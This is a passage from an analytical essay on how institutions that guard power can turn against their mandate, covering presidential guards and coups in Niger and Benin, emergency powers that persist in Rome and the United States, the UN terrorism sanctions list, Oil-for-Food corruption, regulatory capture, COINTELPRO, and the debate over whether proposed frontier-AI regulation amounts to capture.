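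In the invented example, suppose the officer belongs to a rival force and would lose 60 even if he joined a successful coup. Backing the coup would then give him −60q − 100(1 − q) on average, so he deserts only if q is above 0.75. Officers elsewhere know that his unit will probably hold out, so they also think the coup is less likely to succeed.

Counterbalancing can also anger the regular army. De Bruin found no reduction in the number of coup attempts, and attempts became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force. The risk rose after rulers created popular militias or intelligence services, but she found no statistically significant change after they created presidential guards or militarised police. Her case studies only partly fit this pattern. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba built up paramilitary police and stayed in power, while Modibo Keïta of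 Mali created a militia and was overthrown. But Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana was also overthrown, after creating a presidential guard.

De Bruin acknowledges that the new forces may not have caused the extra attempts, because rulers who already expect a coup are more likely to create such forces. She also found that coup attempts rarely lead to civil war but are more likely to when an armed rival force exists. She contrasts two attempts in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless coup in 1963 and one in 1965 that grew into a civil war.

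A broader test gave little support to coup-proofing, meaning measures meant to protect rulers from coups. In *When to Expect a Coup D'État*, Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016) examined 66 factors that earlier researchers had linked to coups, using monthly data for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. They ran more than three million regressions with different combinations of factors. They called a factor robust if more than 90 per cent of the distribution of its estimated effect across these regressions lay on one side of zero. Slow economic growth, government crises and purges met this standard, but the number of separate military organisations, their measure of coup-proofing, did not.

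This conflicts with De Bruin's work less than it seems to. Gassebner and colleagues tested whether coup attempts happen, and De Bruin also found that counterbalancing does not reduce them. Her favourable result is that counterbalancing makes attempts less likely to succeed, which Gassebner and colleagues did not test. Gutmann, one of Gassebner's co-authors, wrote in a review of De Bruin's book that his own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing and that her findings were consistent with that research. He and his co-authors also warned that their test is very strict, so a factor that fails it may still matter.

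Coup success rates are hard to interpret because plotters choose when to act. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that they wait until their chances justify the risk of execution, so the success rate reflects how much risk they will accept more than the regime's strength. If plotters judged their chances well, a good defence would reduce the number of attempts and leave the success rate roughly unchanged. De Bruin found almost the reverse, which may mean that plotters often underestimate the forces that will resist them.

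### What a palace guard adds

*If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) examines what happened to the leader in 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Holding other factors at their medians, Matthews estimated that plotters who captured the leader had an 84 per cent chance of success, compared with 25 per cent for those who did not. A captured leader cannot call for help, and plotters can force him to resign on television, as happened to Mali's president in 2020.

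The estimated chance of capture was 28 per cent in countries with a presidential guard outside the army's command and 56 per cent in those without one. Guards help largely by gaining time. In Saigon in November 1960, President Diem's guards held off rebels at the palace until loyal divisions arrived from outside the city. Sheikh Mujibur Rahman of Bangladesh had a militia of 30,000 but no presidential guard. In August 1975, rebel soldiers broke into his house and killed him while others besieged the militia in its stations.

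These estimates make guards look safer than they are, because Matthews left out coups that guards helped to plan. That made sense for his question, which was whether guards can protect a leader from other people. But a ruler deciding whether to have a guard needs to count coups involving the guards as well as coups by others.

If guards affect the outcome only by preventing capture, Matthews's figures imply that coup attempts by other soldiers succeed about 58 per cent of the time without a guard and 42 per cent with a loyal one. A loyal guard therefore defeats about 16 more coups per 100 attempts. If guards succeed in their own coups at the 76 per cent rate that Albrecht and colleagues found for elite officers, about 21 attempts by guards would cancel that benefit. By this rough calculation, a guard makes a ruler safer only if it attempts fewer than about one coup for every five that other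 soldiers attempt. The true threshold could be quite different, because the figures come from different datasets and many elite officers are not guards.

### Niger in 2021 and 2023

Niger's presidential guard stopped one coup and carried out another within 28 months. According to ADF, the magazine of the United States Africa Command, President Mahamadou Issoufou built up the guard during his ten years in office because he believed an elite force would protect him from coups. General Abdourahamane Tchiani commanded it from 2011. In March 2021, the guard defeated soldiers who attempted a coup two days before Issoufou's successor, Mohamed Bazoum, was to be inaugurated.

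Bazoum had not chosen the guard that protected him. He cut it from 2,000 soldiers to about 700 and began to examine its budget. In April 2023 he also removed the military's chief of staff, General Salifou Mody. On 26 July the guard detained Bazoum in his home, which stood inside its base. Several reports said he had planned to force Tchiani to retire within days.

Becker and Stigler's formula helps explain the timing. Tchiani had a lot to lose from a failed coup while he expected to keep a powerful job, but much less reason to stay loyal if he expected to lose it anyway. Political grievances may have mattered too, since some analysts thought that many soldiers had lost patience with civilian leaders. But Bazoum was weakening the guard gradually and openly, which gave its commander a motive and time to act. Cutting the guard by two-thirds did not protect Bazoum, because 700 soldiers were enough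 to detain him in a house they already surrounded.

On 27 July the army command backed the coup, saying it wanted to avoid fighting between the forces. An adviser to Bazoum said Mody had played a key role in winning the military over, and Tchiani made Mody vice president of the junta. Officers who might have preferred Bazoum had little reason to expect others to fight for him, since he was already a prisoner.

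### Benin in December 2025

In Benin, the attackers came from a different elite unit, the Special Forces Group, which had led the fight against jihadists in the north. On 7 December 2025, some of its members seized the national television station and took senior officers hostage. They attacked President Patrice Talon at about 5 a.m. but failed to capture him, according to ICTJ's *Benin Government Says Short-Lived Coup Left Casualties on Both Sides* (2025). The government regained control within hours, which DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) credits to the presidential guard and regional partners.

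The plotters in Benin held the television station but not the president, while Tchiani had held Niger's president from the start. The Benin ringleader, Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri, also seems to have been outside the political elite, which usually makes a coup less likely to succeed. But it is unclear whether Benin's guard would have stopped the coup alone, because Nigeria carried out airstrikes and ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, intervened quickly. In 2023, a standoff between ECOWAS and other states in the region had delayed any rescue in Niger. Beverly Ochieng, an analyst, told DW that faster action might have stopped that coup too.

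*African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap* (Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes, 2026) connects Benin to coups by elite or combat-hardened units in Mali, Burkina Faso, Guinea and Niger. Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes argue that governments and foreign partners gave these units training, equipment and prestige while neglecting the ministries and promotion systems that should control them, and that the soldiers came over time to see themselves as the state's real protectors. The argument is plausible, but all the examples are countries where a coup or an attempt took place. Estimating how much elite units raise the risk would also require looking at units that stayed loyal.

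### Guardians without troops

The IAEA, the OPCW and Interpol have no armies, so their leaders cannot use them to overthrow a government by force. A dismissed director who refused to leave would need staff to obey him, banks to accept his signature and governments to deal with him. Each of them would want to know what the others were going to do, as officers do during a coup, though they would risk far less by guessing wrong. Member states could settle the matter by agreeing in advance who takes over after a dismissal and by announcing the change together. If they split, the dismissed director might hold on for months.

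Control of information is a risk even in an unarmed body. One researcher noted that Bazoum's guards were the only security forces in direct contact with him, which made it easy for them to take control. A governing board that learns about inspections only through the director depends on him in a similar way. A second office that reports directly to the board could act as a counterweight. De Bruin's cases suggest that its staff would be more likely to resist a takeover if they expected to lose their jobs under the usurper. Madison's rule also applies, so the director should not control their appointments or pay. The new office might cause resentment, as new security forces do, but data on soldiers cannot show how serious that would be among civil servants.

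When states lend troops to an international body, each contingent also answers to its own government, so a commander would have to win over several governments or their officers to seize power. This protection is weaker if one country supplies most of the soldiers. It might vanish if the enforcers were machines whose actions did not depend on which side was likely to win.

An international body with its own force, such as the imagined agency that closes dangerous laboratories, could learn more directly from Niger. Tchiani had commanded the guard for twelve years, and shorter terms would give a commander less time to build a personal following. The agency's leaders should not live on the force's base or depend on the force for communications. If they dismiss a commander, they should have his successor in place before he finds out. Shrinking the force is a poor substitute for these precautions,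 because even a small unit can capture a director in his office, and a unit too small to do that could hardly close a guarded laboratory.

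## Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

The Roman republic limited its most powerful office, the dictatorship, to six months. When an invasion or revolt looked too dangerous for the two consuls to handle jointly, the senate asked one of them to name a dictator, who could command everyone in the state, including the consuls, until he finished his task or his term ran out. In the most famous case, which Roman writers placed in 458 BC, Cincinnatus left his farm, rescued a surrounded army and resigned after about two weeks. Much of that story is probably legend, but Rome appointed dozens of dictators over three centuries, and as far as the surviving histories show, none refused to step down.

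Other rules supported the time limit. A consul who called for a dictator had to give the extra power to somebody else, so he gained little by exaggerating the danger. The dictator had a specific task, sometimes just holding an election. The senate and the tribunes stayed in place, and his soldiers were citizens who expected to go home after the campaign.

Rome had not used the dictatorship for 120 years when Sulla revived it in 82 BC, after winning a civil war. With his army in control of the city, an assembly made him dictator to write laws and put the state in order, and set no end date. He resigned within about three years, but only because he chose to. Caesar removed the time limit in stages. He was dictator for eleven days in 49 BC, to run elections, then for a year, then for ten years, and early in 44 BC he became dictator for life. A group of senators killed him about a month later,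 and Mark Antony had the office abolished. Augustus, the first emperor, ruled without it. In 27 BC the senate gave him command of the main frontier provinces for ten years, and it renewed the grant each time it expired until he died in AD 14.

### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the United States government had grown through a ratchet, in which powers grow in a crisis and do not fully shrink back afterwards. When a war or a depression makes people demand action, legislators hurriedly grant broad powers, and the government hires staff and sets up agencies to use them. When the crisis passes, some of the powers go, but many of the agencies remain, along with the people who benefit from them and the court rulings that upheld them. The public has also got used to a more powerful government.

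Higgs compared the government after a crisis with what it would have become without one. Suppose its spending is 10 before a war and would have grown to 12 without the war. If spending rises to 40 during the war and then falls to 15, the ratchet accounts for 3 of the increase of 5. Nobody can observe the 12, so any measurement of the ratchet depends on a guess at that figure.

The usual evidence is public spending. The economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman, who described a similar effect in 1961, found that British government spending rose from about an eighth of national income before the First World War to about a quarter in the 1920s. The American figures support the theory less well. Federal spending rose from about 10 per cent of GDP in 1940 to over 40 per cent in 1944, but fell back to about 11 per cent by 1948. It rose again in the Cold War, which was arguably a new crisis.

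Spending is a poor measure of security powers, because a power to freeze bank accounts costs very little to keep. Higgs cared more about the scope of government authority than about budgets. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control commerce with Germany and its allies. In March 1933, in peacetime, Franklin Roosevelt used it to close the country's banks during a panic. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson restricted American companies' investments abroad by citing an emergency that Harry Truman had declared for the Korean War. According to the journalist Becky Little, a Senate committee formed in 1973 found that Truman's emergency was still in effect, along with Roosevelt's bank emergency and two of Richard Nixon's.

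### American emergencies still in force

Congress ended all four with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the Act a declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress could originally cancel one by a simple majority in both houses. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such cancellations unconstitutional because they bypassed the president. Diamond (2026) points out in *One Emergency After Another* that Congress now effectively needs two-thirds of both houses to overcome a veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him.

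The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations between November 1979 and June 2026. Presidents had declared or renewed 47 of them within the previous year, and 24 of those were more than ten years old. Another 34 had ended. The list records neither an ending nor a recent renewal for the remaining ten, including the 2009 swine flu emergency. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a similar total of 48 in force.

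Most of these emergencies rest on a 1977 law that lets presidents block foreign assets and transactions. They often last nearly a decade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. In September 2026 Trump renewed the emergency that George W. Bush had declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It was the 25th annual renewal in a row, and the official notice gave little explanation beyond "the terrorist threat continues" (Zhang 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

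A president can also declare a new emergency on the same subject after an earlier one lapses. Trump declared one in 2020 over foreign equipment in the electricity grid, and nobody renewed it. In August 2026 he declared another, in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*. Between 1983 and 2001, presidents declared six emergencies to keep export controls in force after the law authorizing them had expired, and the last of the six was still in effect in 2026.

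Presidents have also used emergency powers for more purposes. Diamond counted presidential orders that used emergency powers outside the 1977 law, and found that Trump issued about as many in one year as any other recent president had in a whole tenure. On the first day of his second term, Trump declared an energy emergency, saying that the country produced too little energy. Federal agencies used the declaration to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews, while the administration was blocking wind farms. Diamond works for an environmental law centre and opposes the policy, but blocking wind farms does seem inconsistent with declaring an energy shortage.

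Courts sometimes block new uses of an emergency law. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the 1977 law does not allow a president to impose tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*. Trump withdrew the tariffs the same day, but a month later he renewed the trade emergency he had declared to justify most of them.

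### Emergency rules in other countries

About nine in ten modern constitutions contain explicit emergency provisions. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* covers 853 declarations, of which 115, or about 13 per cent, were unlawful. Most emergencies therefore begin legally, and a court that checks only whether the government followed the procedure would uphold them.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, asked whether emergency provisions help governments cope with natural disasters. They found the more advantages a constitution gives the executive in an emergency, the more people die in a disaster of a given severity. They had not expected this, and think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. They also found that basic rights suffer more where an emergency is easier to declare.

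These are correlations, and countries that give their executives generous emergency powers may differ in other ways that increase deaths. The research also covers only powers written into constitutions. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* makes clear that the definition leaves out emergency powers in ordinary statutes, which include all the American powers described above.

### Do the powers recede?

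Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, argue that the ratchet theory never explains what lets powers rise but stops them from falling. If citizens can see that a temporary power will become permanent, they should refuse to grant it. They think new technology and a changing population explain the growth of executive power better than a series of crises does. They also doubt that a ratchet would always be bad, since a crisis may reveal that the old powers were too weak.

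Many emergency powers have receded. The United States ended rationing, most price controls and the internment of Japanese Americans soon after the Second World War, and Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023. The 34 terminated emergencies on the Brennan Center's list also support Posner and Vermeule, but less strongly than it first appears, because several ended when a president replaced them with a new emergency on the same subject.

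But the American cases do contain a mechanism. Suppose a president thinks there is a probability p of a terrorist attack next year, whether or not he renews an emergency. If he lets it lapse and an attack follows, the blame will cost him B. Renewing it costs him c. He does better to renew whenever

pB > c.

If p is 2 per cent, B is 50 and c is 0.1, he compares an expected cost of 1 with a cost of 0.1 and signs the renewal. The inequality doesn't include the power's usefulness, so without panicking or being irrational, he would sign even if the power did nothing to prevent attacks. Bradley (2013) mentions two further possibilities, that officials exploit an emergency to gain power and that decisions made during one become precedents in normal times.

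The inequality also suggests which powers will recede. Rationing and pandemic restrictions annoyed millions of voters, so keeping them was politically damaging (c was high). Asset freezes fall mostly on foreigners who cannot vote, and the president can renew them with a signature. On Posner and Vermeule's point about foresight, Congress did see the danger in 1976 and kept a way to cancel emergencies by majority vote, but a court ruling removed that check seven years later.

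Duration alone does not prove that a power is excessive. Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in emergencies and asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. The Iran emergency is 47 years old, but the United States was in open conflict with Iran in 2026, and a careful legislature might well have kept the emergency in force. The stronger evidence of a ratchet is that presidents can extend any emergency without showing that it is still justified.

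### The Security Council's terrorism list

In October 1999 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1267, which ordered all states to freeze the Taliban's funds until the Taliban, who then governed most of Afghanistan, handed over Osama bin Laden. A committee of all fifteen Council members ran the sanctions. In December 2000 the Council extended the freeze to bin Laden and his associates and told the committee to keep a list of them. These measures would expire after twelve months unless the Council renewed them.

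In January 2002, after the September 11 attacks and the fall of the Taliban government, Resolution 1390 removed the sanctions' link to Afghanistan and their expiry date. The Council would review the measures after a year and either let them continue or "improve" them. A permanent member's veto, which could previously have ended the sanctions by blocking a renewal, could now keep them in place by blocking a repeal.

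The list grew quickly after the attacks, mostly with names the United States proposed, and reached 488 by mid-2008. When a government submitted a name, the committee added it unless another member objected, at first within 48 hours. Early proposals often came with very little evidence, and most members could not check it. A listed person lost access to all his money and could not travel abroad. Nobody heard his side beforehand, and he might first learn of the listing when his bank refused a payment.

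To get off the list, he had to persuade a government to take up his case, and then all fifteen committee members had to agree. Adding a name also required all fifteen to agree, but the other members usually trusted the proposing state's intelligence, so names were easier to add than to remove. This is the kind of mechanism that Posner and Vermeule found missing from the ratchet theory.

In November 2001 the committee listed three Swedish citizens linked to Al Barakaat, a Somali money-transfer network. Sweden lobbied for their removal, and two came off the list in 2002, but the third stayed on until 2006. Staff of the 9/11 Commission later reported that investigators had failed to substantiate the claim that the network funded terrorism. People from countries with less influence than Sweden, or whose own government wanted them on the list, had little chance of getting off it. When the committee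 finally reviewed all 488 names, it removed 45.

In 2004 the Council created a team of experts to monitor the sanctions, and in 2015 it extended them to Islamic State. Interpol has added several tools to its original ones, including special notices about people on the sanctions list.

### Kadi and the Ombudsperson

Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, went on the list in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets there two days later. He sued in the EU's courts. A lower court ruled against him in 2005, reasoning that it had little power to review a measure the Security Council had required.

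The European Court of Justice disagreed in September 2008. It held that the EU regulation carrying out the Council's resolution had to respect fundamental rights like any other EU law, though it did not claim any power to review the resolution itself. The judges accepted that the authorities need not warn someone before freezing his money, because he might move it, but they had to give him their reasons afterwards and let him answer. The authorities had given Kadi no reasons, so a court could not judge whether the freeze was justified. The Court annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi and Al Barakaat, but left it in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

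The European Commission then sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons, read his reply and kept his assets frozen. He sued and won again. The committee removed him from the list in October 2012, eleven years after adding him. He had had a right to a hearing since 2008 but waited four more years to get his money back. In 2013 the Court of Justice confirmed that the EU had produced no evidence to support the allegations.

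The ruling left European governments at risk of breaking either EU law or the United Nations Charter. This was one of the pressures that led the Council to create the Office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009. A listed person can petition the Ombudsperson without help from any government. The Ombudsperson collects information from states, meets the petitioner where possible, and reports to the committee on whether there is still a reasonable and credible basis for the listing.

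At first the committee could ignore the report. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all fifteen members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. A single member can no longer keep a name on the list just by withholding consent. Most completed petitions have led to removal, and in the ten years after the change no state used either method to block one.

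The office is still much weaker than a court. It cannot force a state to share intelligence, and a permanent member could block a removal if the recommendation went to the full Council. It considers whether a listing is justified now, so it does not declare that an old one was wrong or award compensation. It covers only the al-Qaida and Islamic State list, and people on the Taliban list and the Council's other sanctions lists have no equivalent. Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, a Swiss judge who held the post from 2018, resigned in 2021 and complained that the terms of the job did not make it properly independent. The sanctions have no end date, but the Ombudsperson's mandate expires in June 2027 unless the Council renews it.

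Political influence is still a faster way off the list. In November 2025 the Council voted to remove Syria's president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, a former al-Qaida commander, a few days before he visited the White House.

### General duties under Resolution 1373

On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks, the Council adopted Resolution 1373, which ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them refuge and tighten border controls. Earlier resolutions had mostly dealt with a particular country or conflict. Resolution 1373 imposed permanent general duties, as a treaty might, but fifteen governments had written it and no parliament had ratified it.

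Resolution 1373 did not define terrorism, so each government could choose its own definition while telling the Council it was complying. Ethiopia passed a broad anti-terrorism law in 2009 and used it to imprison journalists, including Eskinder Nega, whom a court sentenced to 18 years in 2012. Ethiopia's rulers had jailed critics before and might have done so without the resolution, but a global duty to pass such laws made this one easier to defend abroad.

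The Council set up a committee to monitor compliance, gave it a permanent expert staff in 2004 and went on adding duties. In 2017 it required states to collect biometric data and airline passenger records to identify terrorists. If a government wrongly treats someone as a terrorist under these laws, he cannot petition the Ombudsperson, because he is not on a United Nations list. Repealing Resolution 1373 would not help him much either, since the laws that states passed to comply with it would stay in force until each state repealed its own.

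## Corruption and ideological capture from within

Officials can stop serving a guardian's mandate without seizing its powers or keeping them past a deadline. Some take bribes, some favour an industry or a government because their own interests depend on it, and some sincerely believe they are doing their job.

### Payment: the Oil-for-Food programme

The Security Council banned trade with Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and Iraqi civilians suffered badly. In 1995 the Council offered to let Iraq sell oil if buyers paid into an account controlled by the United Nations and the money was spent mainly on food, medicine and other civilian goods. The programme ran from 1996 to 2003 and handled $64 billion. To win Saddam Hussein's agreement, the Council let Iraq choose who bought its oil and who supplied its goods, and Iraq charged companies for being chosen.

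From late 2000, oil buyers paid surcharges that Iraq demanded as a share of their profit. They made this profit because the official price was usually a little below the market price. For example, a buyer who could resell a $20 barrel for $20.40 might pay $20 into the United Nations account and 25 cents into an account that Iraq controlled, and keep 15 cents.

Suppliers paid the Iraqi government kickbacks, often of about 10 per cent, which it described as fees for transport or after-sales service. A company selling wheat worth $10 million could invoice the United Nations account for $11 million and pass the extra million to the government. This cost the company nothing, because the money came from funds meant for Iraqi civilians. As in Tirole's model of the engineer and the worker, both parties gained at the expense of a third who had no part in the deal.

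The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005) examined both surcharges and kickbacks. The committee, led by former US Federal Reserve head Paul Volcker, found that about 2,200 of the programme's 4,500 companies had been involved in these payments, and that Iraq had collected some $1.8 billion, Dawn reported. Kickbacks made up more than $1.5 billion of this, according to CBS News. The committee also estimated that Iraq smuggled $10.99 billion worth of oil outside the programme, according to a summary on ReliefWeb, which is about six times what it collected in surcharges and kickbacks.

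The Volcker inquiry concluded that Benon Sevan, director of the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, had corruptly received nearly $150,000 from oil deals, which he denied. That misconduct, though serious, cannot explain how billions of dollars in illicit funds got past the Security Council.

A committee of all fifteen Council members oversaw the contracts, and any member could hold one up. The United States and Britain held up many, but mainly because they feared Iraq would use the goods for military purposes. United Nations officials later said they had warned the committee about some 70 suspiciously priced contracts and that it had blocked none of them over price.

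Several Security Council members had reasons not to look closely at abuses of the Oil-for-Food Programme. CBS News reported that Iraq favoured companies from France, Russia and China, because it thought those countries were more willing to lift the sanctions, and refused to sell oil to American, British and Japanese companies. The United States and Britain tolerated smuggling to their allies Jordan and Turkey. The programme's inspectors had no authority over smuggled oil because their job covered only goods the programme financed.

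The Council could act when a powerful member wanted it to. In 2001 the United States and Britain began to withhold agreement on the oil price until after tankers had loaded. Buyers could no longer count on a profit large enough to cover the surcharge, and Iraq dropped the surcharges the following year. When Volcker presented his final report on the programme's management, he criticised the United Nations Secretariat and also blamed the member states and the Council, according to UN News' *No single nation can match UN; credibility must be restored, says Volcker* (2005).

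### Interest: when the regulated shape the rules

Iraq's illicit trade already benefited the companies or allies of the governments on the committee, so nobody had to bribe those governments. Economists call this kind of influence regulatory capture and have mostly studied it in national regulators. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation for themselves and shape it to their advantage. They want the state to keep out competitors, suppress substitutes or fix prices, and they give politicians votes and money in return. He tested this partly on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

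Groups that gain a lot from a rule will fight harder for it than people who each lose a little will fight against it. Suppose a rule costs 100 million consumers $1 each and gives ten companies $100 million between them. Each company would gladly spend $1 million on lobbying to keep its $10 million, but few consumers would spend even an hour opposing the rule to save $1.

Capture should therefore be strongest where the gains are concentrated and the losses are spread out. It also gets easier when the public isn't paying attention, when the regulator depends on the industry for information, and when the regulator's staff hope to work in the industry later. The United States Civil Aeronautics Board met several of these conditions, and in forty years it did not let any new company become a major national airline. But Congress opened the market in 1978 over the objections of most of the big airlines,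 which is hard to explain if the industry controlled its regulation.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think that scholars diagnose capture too readily. They ask anyone alleging capture to show what the public interest required, that policy shifted away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry acted to cause the shift. Many accusations show only that a company likes a rule. Carpenter earlier showed that a drug regulator with no loyalty to industry might still treat established companies better, because it knows more about them and needs less time to judge their products.

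Research on officials who later join the industry is also mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers who left the US Securities and Exchange Commission for private law firms had, if anything, enforced the rules more aggressively. The difference may be that a firm seeking patents benefits directly from a generous examiner, while a law firm wants someone who has shown he can win hard cases. A ban on later employment might prevent some favours but also remove a reason to do the job well.

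### Belief: recruitment, groupthink and cultural capture

Regulators can also adopt an industry's beliefs without expecting anything in return. The law professor James Kwak called this cultural capture in an essay in Carpenter and Moss's book. He argued that regulators are more likely to accept an industry's views when they identify with its members, look up to them, or know them socially. His main example was American financial regulation before the 2008 crisis, when many officials shared the banks' confidence that sophisticated firms could manage their own risks. It is hard to tell how much of that confidence came from social influence, because the officials may simply have found the banks' arguments convincing.

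An agency's recruitment can produce the same uniformity without any outside industry. If half the qualified applicants share the director's outlook and he is three times as likely to hire them as the others, they will make up 75 per cent of the staff. If managers then apply the same preference in two rounds of promotions, the ratio rises from 3:1 to 27:1, and about 96 per cent of senior staff will share the director's outlook. This can happen even if everyone the agency hires is competent and nobody breaks a rule.

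Pressure within a group can then silence the remaining dissenters. The psychologist Irving Janis called this groupthink in the early 1970s, after studying decisions such as President Kennedy's approval of the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. In his account, members of a close group keep their doubts to themselves to preserve its unity, and each one takes the others' silence for agreement. Later experiments only partly supported his theory, but organisations can guard against the problem with little effort by asking for written opinions before the leader gives his own.

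### COINTELPRO

J. Edgar Hoover ran the Federal Bureau of Investigation, the main domestic security agency of the United States, from 1924 until he died in 1972. Almost all his agents were white men, and disagreeing with him could end a career. In 1956, after Supreme Court decisions had made communists harder to prosecute, the Bureau began COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", to disrupt the American Communist Party. The original fear of communists had some basis, because the party took Soviet money and some of its members had spied.

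Details of the programme became public largely through Frank Church's Senate committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) identifies five groups of targets. The Bureau began with the Communist Party, then added the Socialist Workers Party in 1961, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups in 1964, "black nationalist" groups in 1967 and the New Left, which included much of the student and antiwar movement, in 1968. The Klan was murdering people, but many other targets were nonviolent, and most had no link to a foreign power. The Bureau's list of black nationalist "hate" groups included Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which was committed to nonviolence.

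Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired, and spread false rumours that activists were informers, which could get them killed. They also forged messages to provoke feuds between the Black Panthers and rival groups.

Field offices proposed 3,247 actions and headquarters approved 2,370 of them, so this was not the work of a few rogue agents. Headquarters rejected the other 27 per cent, but its reviewers shared the agents' beliefs and mostly considered whether an action would work and whether it might embarrass the Bureau.

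The FBI's stated aims for COINTELPRO were to protect national security and prevent violence, but the Church Committee also identified a third purpose, maintaining the existing social and political order. Hoover and his senior staff hardly distinguished that order from the country's safety, so they could treat a peaceful protester as a threat because of what he might do later. The committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) found that intelligence officials often did not consider whether their actions were legal. At other times they deliberately ignored the law because they believed it did not apply to "national security" work. William Sullivan, who had run the Bureau's domestic intelligence division, testified that he and his colleagues were "just naturally pragmatic" and that he had never heard anyone ask whether the actions were lawful or ethical.

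In March 1971, activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent its files to newspapers. The following month, Hoover formally ended COINTELPRO, the Bureau's covert program against domestic political groups. Better pay or checks for bribery would not have exposed the program, because the agents were not acting for money. An auditor would have needed access to the files and enough independence from the Bureau to ask whether the program was legal or ethical, a question that William Sullivan, the former head of FBI domestic intelligence, said he had never heard anyone there raise.

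International security institutions have some protection against a single national outlook, since the United Nations Charter directs the organisation to recruit staff from as many countries as practicable. But colleagues from fifty countries may share the same professional training and blind spots.

### Who would capture an AI regulator?

When heads of AI companies asked for regulation in 2023, critics accused them of seeking regulatory capture. In autumn 2026 several of them went further and called for slower development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier of AI development. Government or licensed private testers could block a model's release and even its training, according to a newsletter summary by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies,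 as bank supervisors do in banks. Companies would also have to wait, for a suggested 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many businesses building small custom models could not.

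The plan partly addresses this by covering only frontier companies, but that limit could weaken over time. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October Sacks criticised a bill he said Anthropic had written, which treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as frontier systems. A start-up that trains a model with 10²⁴ operations and doubles that amount every year would pass this threshold in a little over three years, even if the most advanced models used far more computing by then. Legislators could prevent this by raising the threshold as computing gets cheaper.

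Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller competitors. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him opposing a broad ban on stricter state laws and any weakening of companies' liability for harm. An industry seeking protection would normally want both, so his opposition is evidence against Sacks's charge.

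Anthropic's own conduct is harder to interpret. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But it adopted a waiting period of only 14 days, which *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) connects to pressure from investors and competitors. A company would want the law to bind its rivals before it slowed down much itself whether it sincerely feared a race or hoped to hold its rivals back.

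Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should police itself even if his concern is genuine. The same question applies to Sacks's position, since he told CBS News in September that developers were responsible for making their technology safe. That would leave the large laboratories in charge, with no regulator to capture.

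One way to apply Carpenter and Moss's standard is to look at how the companies try to change the law. It would be evidence against capture if Anthropic kept supporting a bill after legislators exempted small firms and made large ones pay for the testing, and evidence of capture if it lobbied for tests that only its own methods could pass. Once a regulator existed, researchers could check whether it treated laboratories differently after similar test results. With only a handful of frontier companies, it might take years to collect enough cases for a statistical comparison, so the regulator should publish its reasons for each decision.

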